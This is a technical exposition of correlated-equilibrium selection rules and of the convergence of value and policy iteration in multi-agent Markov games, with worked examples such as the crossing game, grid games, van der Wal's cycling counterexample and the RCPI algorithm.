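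The libertarian result is not an equilibrium. Each driver goes in their own favourite equilibrium, so the rule makes both go, and either would gain 2 by yielding. The rule does return an equilibrium when the players' favourites coincide. It also does so in two-player zero-sum games, where any optimal strategy for one player is a best response to any optimal strategy for the other. Zinkevich and colleagues require a selection rule to return an equilibrium, which excludes the libertarian rule. They instead test a "dictatorial" rule, which applies one player's favourite equilibrium to everybody.

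The units of the payoffs affect the egalitarian and republican rules as well as the utilitarian one, because both compare the payoffs of different players. If we double all the column driver's payoffs at the crossing, the utilitarian rule selects the equilibrium in which the column driver always goes. That equilibrium has a total payoff of $2 + 14 = 16$, compared with 15.75 for the equilibrium selected before.

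### The best total in each state may not give the best total overall

A rule that maximises the total in every state can still produce a poor total for the whole game. In the harsher crossing, with the row driver's payoff for going alone raised from 1 to 1.001, the utilitarian rule makes the row driver always go. If the column driver can first choose between driving to the crossing and taking a detour that gives both drivers 0.4, the column driver expects 0 at the crossing and takes the detour, for a total of 0.8. With a fair traffic light, the column driver would have expected 0.5 at the crossing and driven there, and the total would have been 1.0005.

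*Correlated Equilibria in Competitive Staff Selection Problem* studies a multi-stage hiring game in which exact ties cause a related difficulty. The utilitarian equilibrium of the two-stage game does not have unique values, so simple recursion cannot find the best utilitarian equilibrium of a longer game. In this hiring game, the egalitarian equilibrium avoids the problem and has the same form for any number of stages.

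### Rules with a unique answer

A different kind of objective removes ties. Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria*, choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy,

$$H(p) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{1}{p(a)} ,$$

which is largest when $p$ spreads its probability evenly. Only one equilibrium can have the highest entropy. If two different ones did, their average would also be an equilibrium, because the polytope is convex, and it would have strictly higher entropy than either. With a linear objective, the average of two optimal equilibria is only as good as they are, so ties can survive.

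Ortiz and colleagues motivate the rule with players who want to agree on a joint strategy but also be hard to predict. Among equilibria with the same distribution of the other players' actions, the one it selects makes a player's action as uncertain as possible to someone who knows what the others did.

If the chosen equilibrium gives every joint action some probability, it has the form

$$p(a) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_i \sum_{b_i \ne a_i} \lambda_i(a_i,b_i)\,\big[u_i(a) - u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\big]\Big) .$$

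The exponent is a weighted gain like the one in the proof that equilibria exist. The weights $\lambda$ are at least 0, and a weight can be positive only if its incentive constraint holds with equality. With ten players and four actions each, 120 weights describe a distribution over more than a million joint actions. Ortiz and colleagues' algorithm finds the weights by repeatedly raising each one when the player would gain from the corresponding switch and lowering it, but never below 0, when the player would lose.

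At the crossing, only the two "go" constraints hold with equality, each with weight $(\ln 2)/5$. Both drivers yield with probability 0.258, each goes alone with probability 0.297, and they collide with probability 0.148. Each driver gets an average payoff of about 4.22, less than the $4\tfrac23$ of the mixed Nash equilibrium. Spreading the probability evenly puts some of it on collisions, so a unique answer is not necessarily good for the players.

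The formula can't give any action probability 0, because an exponential is never 0, but every correlated equilibrium gives probability 0 to an action that is always worse than another. Ortiz and colleagues handle such cases by allowing small violations of the constraints. In *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021), Marris, Muller and colleagues replace entropy with the Gini impurity, $1 - \sum_a p(a)^2$. This is also largest for an even spread, and the same averaging argument shows that its maximum is unique. Because the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, standard quadratic programming software can solve the problem in polynomial time, and the solution can include zeros. At the crossing, this method gives probabilities of 9/34 for both yielding, 10/34 for each driver going alone and 5/34 for a collision, and each driver gets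 about 4.24. Marris and colleagues also prove that rescaling a player's payoffs, or adding a constant to them, does not change the solution.

They also tighten the constraints so that obeying must beat every alternative by a margin. At the crossing, the largest possible margin is 1/2 when it is applied to the multiplied constraints. Only the fair traffic light achieves this margin, and it gives each driver 4.5.

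Marris and colleagues compare several rules for choosing an equilibrium within a training method that keeps a table of complete policies, finds a correlated equilibrium of that table, and then adds the players' best responses to the table. They conclude that maximising the players' total payoff helps to exploit good outcomes, but that the method must choose at random among ties to avoid getting stuck. Maximum Gini selection consistently did well in their games, which included three-player poker and a negotiation between a smuggler and a sheriff.

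*Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* extends the entropy rule from one-shot games to Markov games. It defines a single distribution over joint actions for each state and computes these distributions with a convex optimisation method similar to value iteration.

### Small changes in payoffs can cause large jumps

A unique choice can still change abruptly when the payoffs change slightly. Consider this game, where $e$ is a small number.

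| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 + $e$ |
| **Bottom** | 3 + $e$, 0 | 1, 1 |

When $e = 0$, the constraint for a row player who hears "Top" is $p_{TL}(3-3) + p_{TR}(0-1) \ge 0$, so $p_{TR}$ must be 0. The column player's constraint likewise requires $p_{BL} = 0$. Every mixture of Top-Left and Bottom-Right satisfies the remaining constraints, and the highest total payoff is 6.

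For any $e$ above 0, Bottom is better than Top whatever the column player does, and Right is better than Left whatever the row player does. The only equilibrium is therefore Bottom-Right, where each player gets 1, for a total of 2. Under all four of Greenwald and Hall's rules, each player's payoff drops from 3 at $e = 0$ to 1 for any positive $e$. The maximum-entropy and maximum-Gini rules give probability 1/2 to each of the two outcomes at $e = 0$, so under them each player's average payoff drops from 2 to 1.

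In a Markov game, these payoffs are Q-values, so a tiny change in a continuation value can cause the jump. An error of one millionth in an estimate could move a player's value by 2, and that change would then spread to the states that lead to this one.

Allowing each incentive constraint to be violated by up to a small amount $\varepsilon$ makes the change continuous but still very steep. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the best total remains 6 until $e$ reaches 0.001. At $e = 0.002$, Top-Left can have probability at most 1/2, and the best total falls to 4.

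### Learning the Q-values from play

The loops in the previous section need to know every reward and transition probability. Q-learning, a standard method for a single decision maker, estimates Q-values from experience instead. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it updates one entry of its table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big] .$$

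The learning rate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and usually falls over time. Correlated Q-learning keeps one table per player, with an entry for every state and joint action. It replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update with the value of a selected equilibrium.

1. The players take joint action $a$ in state $s$, receive rewards $r_i$, and arrive in state $s'$.
2. A coordinator applies the selection rule to all the players' current Q-values at $s'$, which gives a distribution $\pi(s')$.
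3. For every player $i$, the algorithm updates

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r_i + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,Q_i(s',a')\Big] .$$

4. Play continues from $s'$, with a slightly lower learning rate.

The bracket uses the one next state that occurred, whereas correlated value iteration averages over all possible next states. Each step updates only the entry for the joint action just played, so the players must keep trying every joint action in every state. Two players on a three-by-three grid can occupy 72 pairs of different squares. With four moves each, they have 16 joint actions, so their two tables have up to $72 \cdot 16 \cdot 2 = 2{,}304$ entries.

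The linear program contains every player's incentive constraints, so it needs every player's Q-values. Players must therefore observe one another's actions and rewards, or a central coordinator must keep the Q-tables. Unless the rule is libertarian, someone also has to draw the joint action and send the recommendations. Players who solved the program separately could break a tie differently, and at the crossing both could decide it was their turn to go. Lee and colleagues study equilibrium selection in a harder setting, where each player sees only a local observation of the state.

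Without a coordinator, players may settle on a different equilibrium than a program would select. Greenwald and colleagues give an example in which two players get 5 each if both choose D and 4 each if both choose Q. If they choose differently, the one who chose Q gets 3 and the other gets 0. The utilitarian rule selects D for both. But players who respond to a sample of recent play, and occasionally make mistakes, end up at Q for every memory length and sample size in the slides. Q is safer because it earns 3.5 on average against an opponent equally likely to choose either action, while D earns 2.5.

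### Nash-Q and friend-or-foe-Q

Nash-Q, one of two earlier algorithms that replace the maximum differently, uses a Nash equilibrium of the augmented stage game. Like correlated Q-learning, it needs every player's Q-values. Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found a counterexample to a lemma in the original convergence proof and gave stronger assumptions under which the lemma holds. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that Nash-Q converges under restrictions on the stage games that arise during learning.

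In *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, Littman (2001) avoids choosing an equilibrium. A friend-Q player assumes the others will help, and plays their part of the joint action with their own highest Q-value. A foe-Q player assumes the others will do as much harm as possible, and plays the strategy with the highest guaranteed value. Each player needs only their own Q-table. At the crossing, two friend-Q players both go and collide, as under the libertarian rule. Two foe-Q players both yield, because yielding guarantees 2 and going guarantees only 0. They each get 6, more than any of the four rules gives both drivers, but either could get 7 by going instead.

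### Three grid games

Greenwald and Hall tested these algorithms on three games played on a three-by-three grid. Two players start in the bottom corners and simultaneously move one square in any of four directions. If both try to enter the same square and it is not a shared goal, neither moves and both receive a penalty. The game ends when either player reaches their goal, and both score if they arrive together.

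- **First game:** each player's goal is the opposite top corner and is worth 100 points. A collision costs 1 point. The players need four moves each and must stay out of each other's way.
- **Second game:** both players have the same goal, at the top centre, worth 100 points. A collision costs 1 point. A barrier above each starting square blocks an upward move half the time, so the sure way to the goal is through the bottom centre, where only one player fits.
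- **Third game:** the goal is the same, but there are no barriers, and a collision costs 50 points. If both players start by moving up the sides, each earns a bonus of 20. A player who chooses the centre earns 25, so two players who both choose it get $25 - 50 = -25$ each. The first move therefore resembles the crossing game.

After training, each pair of players made 10,000 moves, starting a new game whenever one ended. The average scores per game were as follows.

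| Algorithm | First game | Second game | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 100, 100 | 49, 100 | 100, 125 |
| Friend-Q | No game finished | No game finished | No game finished |
| Foe-Q | 0, 0 (no game finished) | 67, 68 | 120, 120 |
| Utilitarian | 100, 100 | 50, 100 | 116, 116 |
| Egalitarian | 100, 100 | 51, 100 | 117, 117 |
| Republican | 100, 100 | 100, 49 | 125, 100 |
| Libertarian | 100, 100 | 100, 51 | $-10^4$, $-10^4$ (no game finished) |

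All four versions of correlated Q-learning solved the first game. Ordinary Q-learning, in which each player ignores the other's actions, also solved it, so the game does little to distinguish these methods. Foe-Q players never reached their goals, because each assumes that its opponent wants only to do harm, and such an opponent can block the way.

In the second game, letting a fair coin decide who takes the centre is not a stationary equilibrium when $\gamma = 0.9$, even though it would give each player 75 on average. This makes the egalitarian score less surprising. Reaching the goal on the third move is worth $0.9^2 \cdot 100 = 81$ at the start, and trying the barrier is worth half that, 40.5, so each player's value with a fair coin is 60.75. A player sent to the barrier could instead go to the centre, collide, lose 1 point and wait for another toss. This is worth $-1 + 0.9 \cdot 60.75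 \approx 53.7$, which is more than the 40.5 from trying the barrier.

If the same player always gets the centre, the other player's value is 40.5. Causing a collision is worth less, $-1 + 0.9 \cdot 40.5 \approx 35.5$, so the other player accepts the barrier. With these values, the favoured player does best to take the centre whatever the other does. The first move then has only one equilibrium, and all four rules return it.

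Foe-Q gives the weaker player a better result in this game. Both players try their barriers until at least one gets through. Each then scores with probability 2/3, which fits the measured 67 and 68. This behaviour is not an equilibrium, because either player would do better by taking the open centre.

In the third game, the incentive constraints do allow the players to share. In the best symmetric equilibrium at $\gamma = 0.9$, both players move up the sides about 64% of the time, and each takes the centre alone about 18% of the time. The average score is 117.3, close to the measured 116 and 117. Foe-Q players always use the sides and score 120 each, but either could score 125 by switching to the centre.

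The libertarian players fail in the third game for the same reason as at the crossing. Each takes the centre, as in their own favourite equilibrium, and they collide for ever. (At 25 points per move, 10,000 collisions would cost each player 250,000 points, so the recorded $-10^4$ seems to mark an endless run of collisions and not their exact total.)

Hu and Wellman tested Nash-Q on the first two grid games. Learning always converged in the first, which has a single set of equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed in the second, which has three. The stage games in both violated the conditions of their convergence proof, so convergence does not require those conditions. Players were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path with Nash-Q than with ordinary Q-learning.

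### Soccer

Greenwald and Hall's fourth test was a zero-sum soccer game on a small grid. Each player can move in four directions or stay put, and the two players' actions are carried out in random order. If the players collide, only the first to act moves, and that player takes the ball if the other had it. The game ends when a player takes the ball into a goal. The player whose goal it is gets 100 points, and the other gets −100.

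Some positions have no equilibrium in which both players choose a fixed move, because a defender who can predict the attacker's move can block it forever. Utilitarian correlated Q-learning and foe-Q learned the same values and randomised policies, as expected, because every correlated equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives each player the value that player can guarantee. Friend-Q also converged, but to a fixed move that relies on the opponent's help. Ordinary Q-learning did not converge.

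### What "converged" meant in these tests

To measure convergence, Greenwald and Hall plotted how much the Q-value of one chosen state and joint action changed from one step to the next. Correlated Q-learning passed if these changes became very small. The test does not check the other entries of the table, or check directly that no player can gain by deviating.

A falling learning rate can also make the changes small. Suppose the bracket in the update rule alternates forever between 2 and 6 because the program keeps switching between two equilibria. With a learning rate of $1/t$ at the $t$-th update, the Q-value is the average of all the brackets so far. It settles at 4 and its changes shrink to 0, although neither equilibrium has a value of 4. Greenwald and Hall attributed the shrinking changes in ordinary Q-learning in soccer to the falling learning rate.

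Later work gave firmer evidence both for and against convergence. Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) proved convergence for some versions of the algorithm in zero-sum and common-interest games, in a technical report also titled *Correlated Q-Learning*. But Greenwald and colleagues found that value iteration with the egalitarian rule ends in a cycle of policies in the first grid game, where egalitarian learners had each scored a perfect 100. Zinkevich and colleagues then constructed a game in which correlated value iteration, starting from zero, cannot converge to the stationary equilibrium under any selection rule.

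Convergence failures are also common in randomly generated games. Zinkevich and colleagues ran value iteration on random two-player games, with whole-number rewards from 0 to 99 and $\gamma = 0.75$, using eight methods: friend, foe, a utilitarian Nash rule and five rules for choosing a correlated equilibrium. They counted a run as converged if the last of 1,000 rounds changed no value by more than 0.0001, which is a stricter test than following a single Q-value. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the eight methods converged. Failures became more frequent as the number of states grew.

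## In which games does the repetition provably converge?

Correlated value iteration provably converges in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, and in common-interest games, where all players receive the same reward. In randomly generated games, it often fails to converge. Correlated policy iteration is less reliable and can cycle forever even in a zero-sum game with one decision to make.

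### In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium has the same value

Let $u$ be the row player's payoff in a zero-sum stage game, so that the column player gets $-u$. Let $v$ be the minimax value, the most that the row player can guarantee. Suppose that $p$ is a correlated equilibrium, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities it gives to each player's own actions. The row player cannot gain by committing to a fixed action $b$, so

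$$\sum_a p(a)\,u(a) \;\ge\; \max_b u(b,p_2) \;\ge\; v .$$

The second inequality holds because some row action earns at least $v$ against any fixed strategy of the column player. The same argument for the column player gives

$$\sum_a p(a)\,u(a) \;\le\; \min_c u(p_1,c) \;\le\; v .$$

The row player's expected payoff is therefore exactly $v$. The proof uses only the constraints for a coarse correlated equilibrium, so it covers those equilibria too. Because all the inequalities must be equalities, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are optimal strategies, and the players could draw their actions from them independently, without a mediator.

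The argument fails with three players. We can add a third player to the crossing game who has only one action and whose payoff is the negative of the two drivers' total. The payoffs then sum to zero, but the drivers still have all their old equilibria.

### Shapley's contraction

Suppose that the starting values of the two players sum to zero in every state, for example because they are all 0. Every augmented stage game is then zero-sum, and every selection rule that returns an equilibrium gives the row player the same value. Correlated value iteration becomes Shapley's method,

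$$V^{\text{new}}(s) = \operatorname{val}\Big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big],$$

where val is the minimax value of the game with these payoffs.

To prove that the repetition converges, we need to bound how much a game's value can change when its payoffs change. Federgruen (1980), in *Successive Approximation Methods in Undiscounted Stochastic Games*, gives a short argument. Let $A$ and $B$ be two payoff tables of the same size. Suppose the row player uses a strategy $x$ that is optimal in $A$, and the column player uses a strategy $y$ that is optimal in $B$. With these strategies, the row player's average payoff is at least $\operatorname{val} A$ in $A$ and at most $\operatorname{val} B$ in $B$. So $\operatorname{val} A - \operatorname{val} B$ is at most the largest difference between corresponding entries. Swapping $A$ and $B$ gives the same bound on $\operatorname{val}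 B - \operatorname{val} A$.

If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, their stage games differ by at most $\gamma d$ in every entry, so the new values differ by at most $\gamma d$. The error is therefore multiplied by at most $\gamma$ in each round, as it is for a single decision maker. If the starting values do not sum to zero, their sum shrinks at least this fast, and the values still converge to the same limit.

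The changes in the last round also bound the true values. In *Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, van der Wal (1984) proves bounds of this kind for zero-sum games. In a simple form, each state's true value minus its new value lies between $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest change in any state and $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest.

### Common-interest games

In a common-interest game, the joint action with the highest Q-value is always an equilibrium, because no player can raise their own payoff without raising everyone's above the maximum. The utilitarian rule therefore selects it, or a mixture of joint actions that tie for the maximum. If all players start from the same values, the update becomes

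$$V^{\text{new}}(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) ,$$

which is ordinary value iteration for a single decision maker who chooses the whole joint action. It converges at rate $\gamma$. Correlated policy iteration with the utilitarian rule likewise becomes ordinary policy iteration, so it is safe here. The egalitarian and republican rules make the same choice, since all players have the same payoff.

Other selection rules may not converge. Suppose two players stay in one state forever and earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Both (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria in every round. A contrived rule could select (A, A) when the current value is below 15 and (B, B) otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always choosing A is worth 20 to each player and always choosing B is worth 10. Under this rule, value iteration ends up alternating between about 14.74 and 15.26 instead of converging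 to either value. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game under any selection rule.

Greenwald and colleagues proved in 2005 that, when players must learn the Q-values from experience, the repetition converges to stationary correlated equilibrium policies in the same two classes of games.

### Full policy evaluation can cycle in zero-sum games

In 1969, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a method for zero-sum games that works like correlated policy iteration, except that the two players draw their actions independently. It is often fast, and Federgruen noted that it seemed to need less running time and fewer rounds than its main rival, Hoffman and Karp's method.

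Van der Wal gives an example in which it never converges. Two players repeatedly play the game below, with $\gamma = 3/4$. The numbers are payments from the column player to the row player.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 6 |
| **Bottom** | 2 | 1 |

The game ends with probability 2/3 after Top and Right, and always continues after any other joint action. If the current estimate of the game's value is $V$, the augmented stage game is as follows.

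| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | $3 + \tfrac34 V$ | $6 + \tfrac14 V$ |
| **Bottom** | $2 + \tfrac34 V$ | $1 + \tfrac34 V$ |

Starting from $V = 0$, the equilibrium is Top and Left. Repeating it forever is worth $3/(1-\tfrac34) = 12$. At $V = 12$, continuing is bad enough for the column player that it prefers Right, which may end the game, and the row player's best reply is Bottom. Repeating Bottom and Right forever is worth $1/(1-\tfrac34) = 4$. At $V = 4$, ending the game is less attractive to the column player, so the equilibrium is Top and Left again, and the loop alternates between 12 and 4 forever.

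The true value is 8, from playing Top and Right. Whether the loop finds it depends entirely on the starting guess.

| Current value | Equilibrium of the augmented stage game | Value after full evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | Top, Left | 12 |
| Between 6 and 10 | Top, Right | 8 |
| Above 10 | Bottom, Right | 4 |

Value iteration does not have this problem. Starting from 0, it gives 3, 5.25, 6.94, 7.73 and 7.93, so it is within 1% of the true value after five rounds.

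Full evaluation assumes both players will keep playing strategies that suited the old estimate. In a zero-sum game, one player's changes push the value up while the other's push it down, so neither the value nor the policy is guaranteed to improve from round to round.

Van der Wal notes that the method does converge if $\gamma$ is below 1/3. To see why, let $e$ be the largest error before a round and $e'$ the largest error after it. The new values satisfy the evaluation equations for the chosen strategies. Putting the old values on the right side of those equations changes the result by at most $\gamma(e + e')$, and gives exactly the values that value iteration would have produced, whose error is at most $\gamma e$. So

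$$e' \;\le\; \gamma(e+e') + \gamma e, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad e' \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,e .$$

The factor is below 1 exactly when $\gamma < 1/3$. In the example it is 6, so the bound does not prove convergence. In 1973, Rao, Chandrasekaran and Nair published a proof that the method always converges, but the example shows that their proof cannot be repaired.

The selection rule also matters again in policy iteration. Two equilibria of a zero-sum stage game have the same total value, but they may divide it differently between the immediate reward and the continuation. If the estimated continuation values are wrong, the two equilibria can have different values when the players follow them forever.

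### Evaluating against a best response

Hoffman and Karp's 1966 method avoids the cycle by fixing only one player's strategy. Van der Wal's version for total rewards has two steps in each round.

1. Solve every state's stage game, and keep only the column player's strategy.
2. Compute the most that the row player could earn against this strategy in the long run. These are the new values.

In the example, the first round fixes Left. The row player's best reply is Top, which gives a value of 12. The second round fixes Right, as before, but now the row player may choose the best long-run reply. Top is worth 8 against Right and Bottom is worth 4, so the new value is 8 and the method's output stops changing.

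The method converges in general because the values can only fall towards the true ones. After the first round, each value is the most that the row player can earn against an actual strategy, so it is never below the true value. One round of value iteration cannot raise these values, because the column player could keep using the old strategy. The column player's new strategy does at least as well as the old one for one step, and repeating it forever keeps the row player's earnings at or below the values from value iteration. The new values therefore lie between the true values and those from value iteration, so their error shrinks by at least the factor $\gamma$ each round.

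The second step takes a lot of computation because finding the best reply means solving a whole Markov decision process in every round. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) calls this "computationally burdensome". Van der Wal describes a compromise that runs only a fixed number of value-iteration steps against the column player's strategy. One step gives Shapley's method, and infinitely many give Hoffman and Karp's. Rothblum proved in 1979 that the method also converges for any number of steps in between.

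*Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games* (Ren, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) makes a different compromise. It replaces the opponent's best reply with a smooth approximation that is easier to compute when there are many actions. The approximation weights each of the opponent's actions by its probability under the opponent's current strategy. This works well if the best reply already has a reasonable probability, but an action with probability 0 has no influence. In van der Wal's example, every strategy in the cycle is pure, so the smoothed evaluation gives the same 12 and 4 as before.

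### Shorter steps, and why they can fail

In 1991, Filar and Tolwinski tried to remove the cycling but keep the evaluation step, which takes little computation. They started from each state's residual, the amount by which one round of value iteration would change that state's value. The residuals are all 0 only at the true values. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method amounts to Newton's method for minimising the sum of the squared residuals, and Newton's method can overshoot.

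Filar and Tolwinski's algorithm therefore moves from the current values toward the evaluated ones. It tries the full step first, then shorter ones until the sum of squared residuals falls by enough. In van der Wal's example, one round of value iteration changes 12 to 10 and 4 to 6, so the squared residual is 4 at both points. The algorithm rejects the full step from 12 to 4 because it doesn't reduce the squared residual, while a half step lands exactly on 8.

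Filar and Tolwinski claimed to have proved that their algorithm always converges. Pérolat and colleagues found a gap in the proof in 2016 but thought the algorithm worked anyway, according to *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2026). That paper gives a counterexample to the convergence claim, a game in which only the minimising player has a choice.

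- In state 1, the minimiser moves to state 2 or state 3. Either move gives the maximiser a reward of $-\sqrt2/2$.
- State 2 gives the maximiser $-1/2$ at every step forever.
- State 3 gives the maximiser $1/2$ at every step forever.

The minimiser should obviously move to state 2. But if all values start at 0, the two moves look equally good, and the algorithm may pick state 3. With $\gamma = 0.6$, evaluating this choice gives values of about 0.04, −1.25 and 1.25. Suppose the algorithm moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards them. State 2 immediately looks better than state 3, so the residual in state 1 grows. The sum of squares becomes approximately

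$$1 + 0.121\,\alpha + 1.129\,\alpha^2 ,$$

which is above its starting value of 1 for every positive $\alpha$. No step is short enough, and the search for one never ends.

The proof did not account for the kinks in the sum of squares, which occur wherever a player's best action changes. At a kink, the slope the algorithm computes may be wrong for the direction it moves in. The unmodified method solves this game easily, because one full step reveals that state 2 is better and the method then corrects the choice. The counterexample depends on a tie at the start, but Badger and colleagues suspect that the algorithm could also get stuck without one, by taking ever smaller steps towards a kink.

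### Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration

Badger and colleagues propose a simpler repair, Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration (RCPI), which checks whether each full evaluation has helped and uses value iteration if it has not. Ignoring small numerical errors, a round works as follows.

1. Solve every state's stage game at the current values, and evaluate the resulting pair of strategies exactly.
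2. Compute the largest residual, in absolute value, at the evaluated values. If it is at most $\gamma$ times the largest residual at the current values, accept them.
3. Otherwise, if at most $m$ rounds of value iteration are sure to bring the residual down that far, apply them to the evaluated values until it is low enough.
4. If $m$ rounds might not be enough, discard the evaluated values and apply one round of value iteration to the current ones.

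The user chooses $m$. With $m = 0$, the algorithm either accepts the evaluation or discards it. In van der Wal's example, it accepts the first step from 0 to 12 because the residual falls from 3 to 2. It rejects the step from 12 to 4, because the residual would stay at 2, and moves to 10 by value iteration instead. It then reaches 8 in one or two more rounds, depending on how it breaks a tie.

Every round multiplies the largest residual by at most $\gamma$, so RCPI cannot cycle and has the same bound on the number of rounds as value iteration. This guarantee depends on Shapley's contraction, because the fallback is useful only if value iteration is certain to reduce the residual.

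Badger and colleagues tested RCPI on random zero-sum Markov games and on three robust decision problems, in which an adversary can alter the transition probabilities within limits. The three problems were inventory management, gambler's ruin (betting until ruin or a target sum), and moving around a grid. The table gives median running times in seconds on the larger problems, with discount factors from 0.9 to 0.999 and $m = 0$ for RCPI.

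| Problem | States | RCPI | Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Markov games | 200–1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 253.0 |
| Inventory | 40–200 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 23,629.6 |
| Gambler's ruin | 200–1,000 | 54.4 | 54.3 | 106.6 |
| Gridworld | 16–400 | 23.7 | 23.6 | 145.2 |

The abstract claims a speed-up of "several orders of magnitude" over other convergent algorithms. The measured speed-up over value iteration is about 270-fold for inventory and 110-fold for random games, but only sixfold for the grid and twofold for gambler's ruin. Exact evaluation helps less in gambler's ruin because the only reward comes at the target sum, and its effect on state values has to spread back through the states one improvement at a time.

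Hoffman and Karp's method was too slow for the larger problems. On the smaller random games, it took a median of 0.5 seconds, compared with 0.3 for RCPI and 3.4 for value iteration. On the smaller gambler's ruin problems, it took 14.4 seconds, compared with 8.7 for value iteration.

Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method matches RCPI's median times, but the median doesn't show that some runs never finish. Badger and colleagues saw the method get stuck in a cycle on the larger inventory problems, so it can fail even in games that weren't designed to make it fail.

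## Why can the repetition cycle forever in other games?

In a zero-sum game, value iteration always converges, so it can get policy iteration out of a cycle. When the players' interests are only partly opposed, value iteration can cycle too. Zinkevich and colleagues show this with a two-state game that has no chance moves and in which only one player acts at a time.

### A game with two states

Player 1 chooses in state 1, and player 2 chooses in state 2. Each can keep the game in the current state or send it to the other. The discount factor is $\gamma = 3/4$, and the rewards are as follows.

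| | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1:** player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **State 1:** player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **State 2:** player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **State 2:** player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No pair of fixed choices is a stationary equilibrium.

- If player 2 always keeps, state 2 is worth $3/(1-\tfrac34) = 12$ to player 1. Sending is then worth 9 and always keeping only 4, so player 1 sends.
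- If player 1 always sends, player 2 gets about 5.14 from state 2 by always sending and 4 by always keeping, so player 2 sends.
- If player 2 always sends, player 1 gets 0 by always sending and 4 by always keeping, so player 1 keeps.
- If player 1 always keeps, player 2 gets 0 by sending and 4 by always keeping, so player 2 keeps, and we are back at the first case.

Zinkevich and colleagues call games of this kind NoSDE games, for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium". According to *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (2025), Fink and Takahashi proved that every finite discounted game has a stationary equilibrium, so these games must have one too. Since each player has a strict best reply to any deterministic choice by the other, both must randomise in that equilibrium.

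Player 1 randomises only if keeping and sending are equally good. Always keeping is worth 4, so $V_1(1) = 4$. Sending must also be worth 4, so $\tfrac34 V_1(2) = 4$ and $V_1(2) = \tfrac{16}{3}$. Let $q$ be the probability that player 2 sends. Then

$$\tfrac{16}{3} \;=\; q\cdot\tfrac34\cdot 4 \;+\; (1-q)\big(3+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{16}{3}\big) \;=\; 7-4q, \qquad\text{so } q=\tfrac{5}{12}.$$

Player 2's indifference gives $V_2(2) = 4$ and $V_2(1) = \tfrac{16}{3}$ in the same way. If player 1 sends with probability $p$, then

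$$\tfrac{16}{3} \;=\; p\,\big(3+\tfrac34\cdot 4\big) \;+\; (1-p)\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{16}{3} \;=\; 4+2p, \qquad\text{so } p=\tfrac23 .$$

This is the only stationary equilibrium. A mediator can't add another because only one player acts in each state, so a distribution over joint actions is just that player's mixed strategy.

### Policy iteration visits all four deterministic policies

When only one player has a choice, the linear program puts all the probability on the action with the higher Q-value for that player, unless the two Q-values are equal. We can therefore run correlated policy iteration by hand. Below, "send/keep" means that player 1 sends in state 1 and player 2 keeps in state 2.

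1. With all values at 0, only immediate rewards count. Both players prefer 1 to 0, so the policy is keep/keep.
2. Player 1 now compares $1 + \tfrac34\cdot 4 = 4$ for keeping with $\tfrac34\cdot 12 = 9$ for sending, and sends. Player 2 compares 4 for keeping with 0 for sending, and keeps.
3. Player 1 still prefers sending, at 9 against 7.75. Player 2 now expects player 1 to send, which makes state 1 worth 6 to player 2. Sending is therefore worth 4.5 against 4 for keeping, and the policy is send/send.
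4. With both sending, player 1 earns nothing, so keeping (1) beats sending (0). Player 2 still prefers sending, at 5.14 against 4.86.
5. With player 1 keeping, player 2 earns nothing by sending and returns to keeping. Player 1 also prefers keeping, at 4 against 2.25, so the policy is keep/keep again.

The table shows the long-run values of each policy and the most that a player could gain by deviating from it.

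| Round | Policy | State 1 (players 1, 2) | State 2 (players 1, 2) | Largest gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep/keep | 4, 0 | 12, 4 | 5, by player 1 |
| 2 | Send/keep | 9, 6 | 12, 4 | 1.14, by player 2 |
| 3 | Send/send | 0, 6.86 | 0, 5.14 | 4, by player 1 |
| 4 | Keep/send | 4, 0 | 3, 0 | 4, by player 2 |
| 5 | Keep/keep | 4, 0 | 12, 4 | 5, by player 1 |

The cycle contains all four deterministic policies, so the loop enters it from any starting values that do not produce a tie. If the loop stops in any round of the cycle, some player can gain more than 1 by deviating from the resulting policy.

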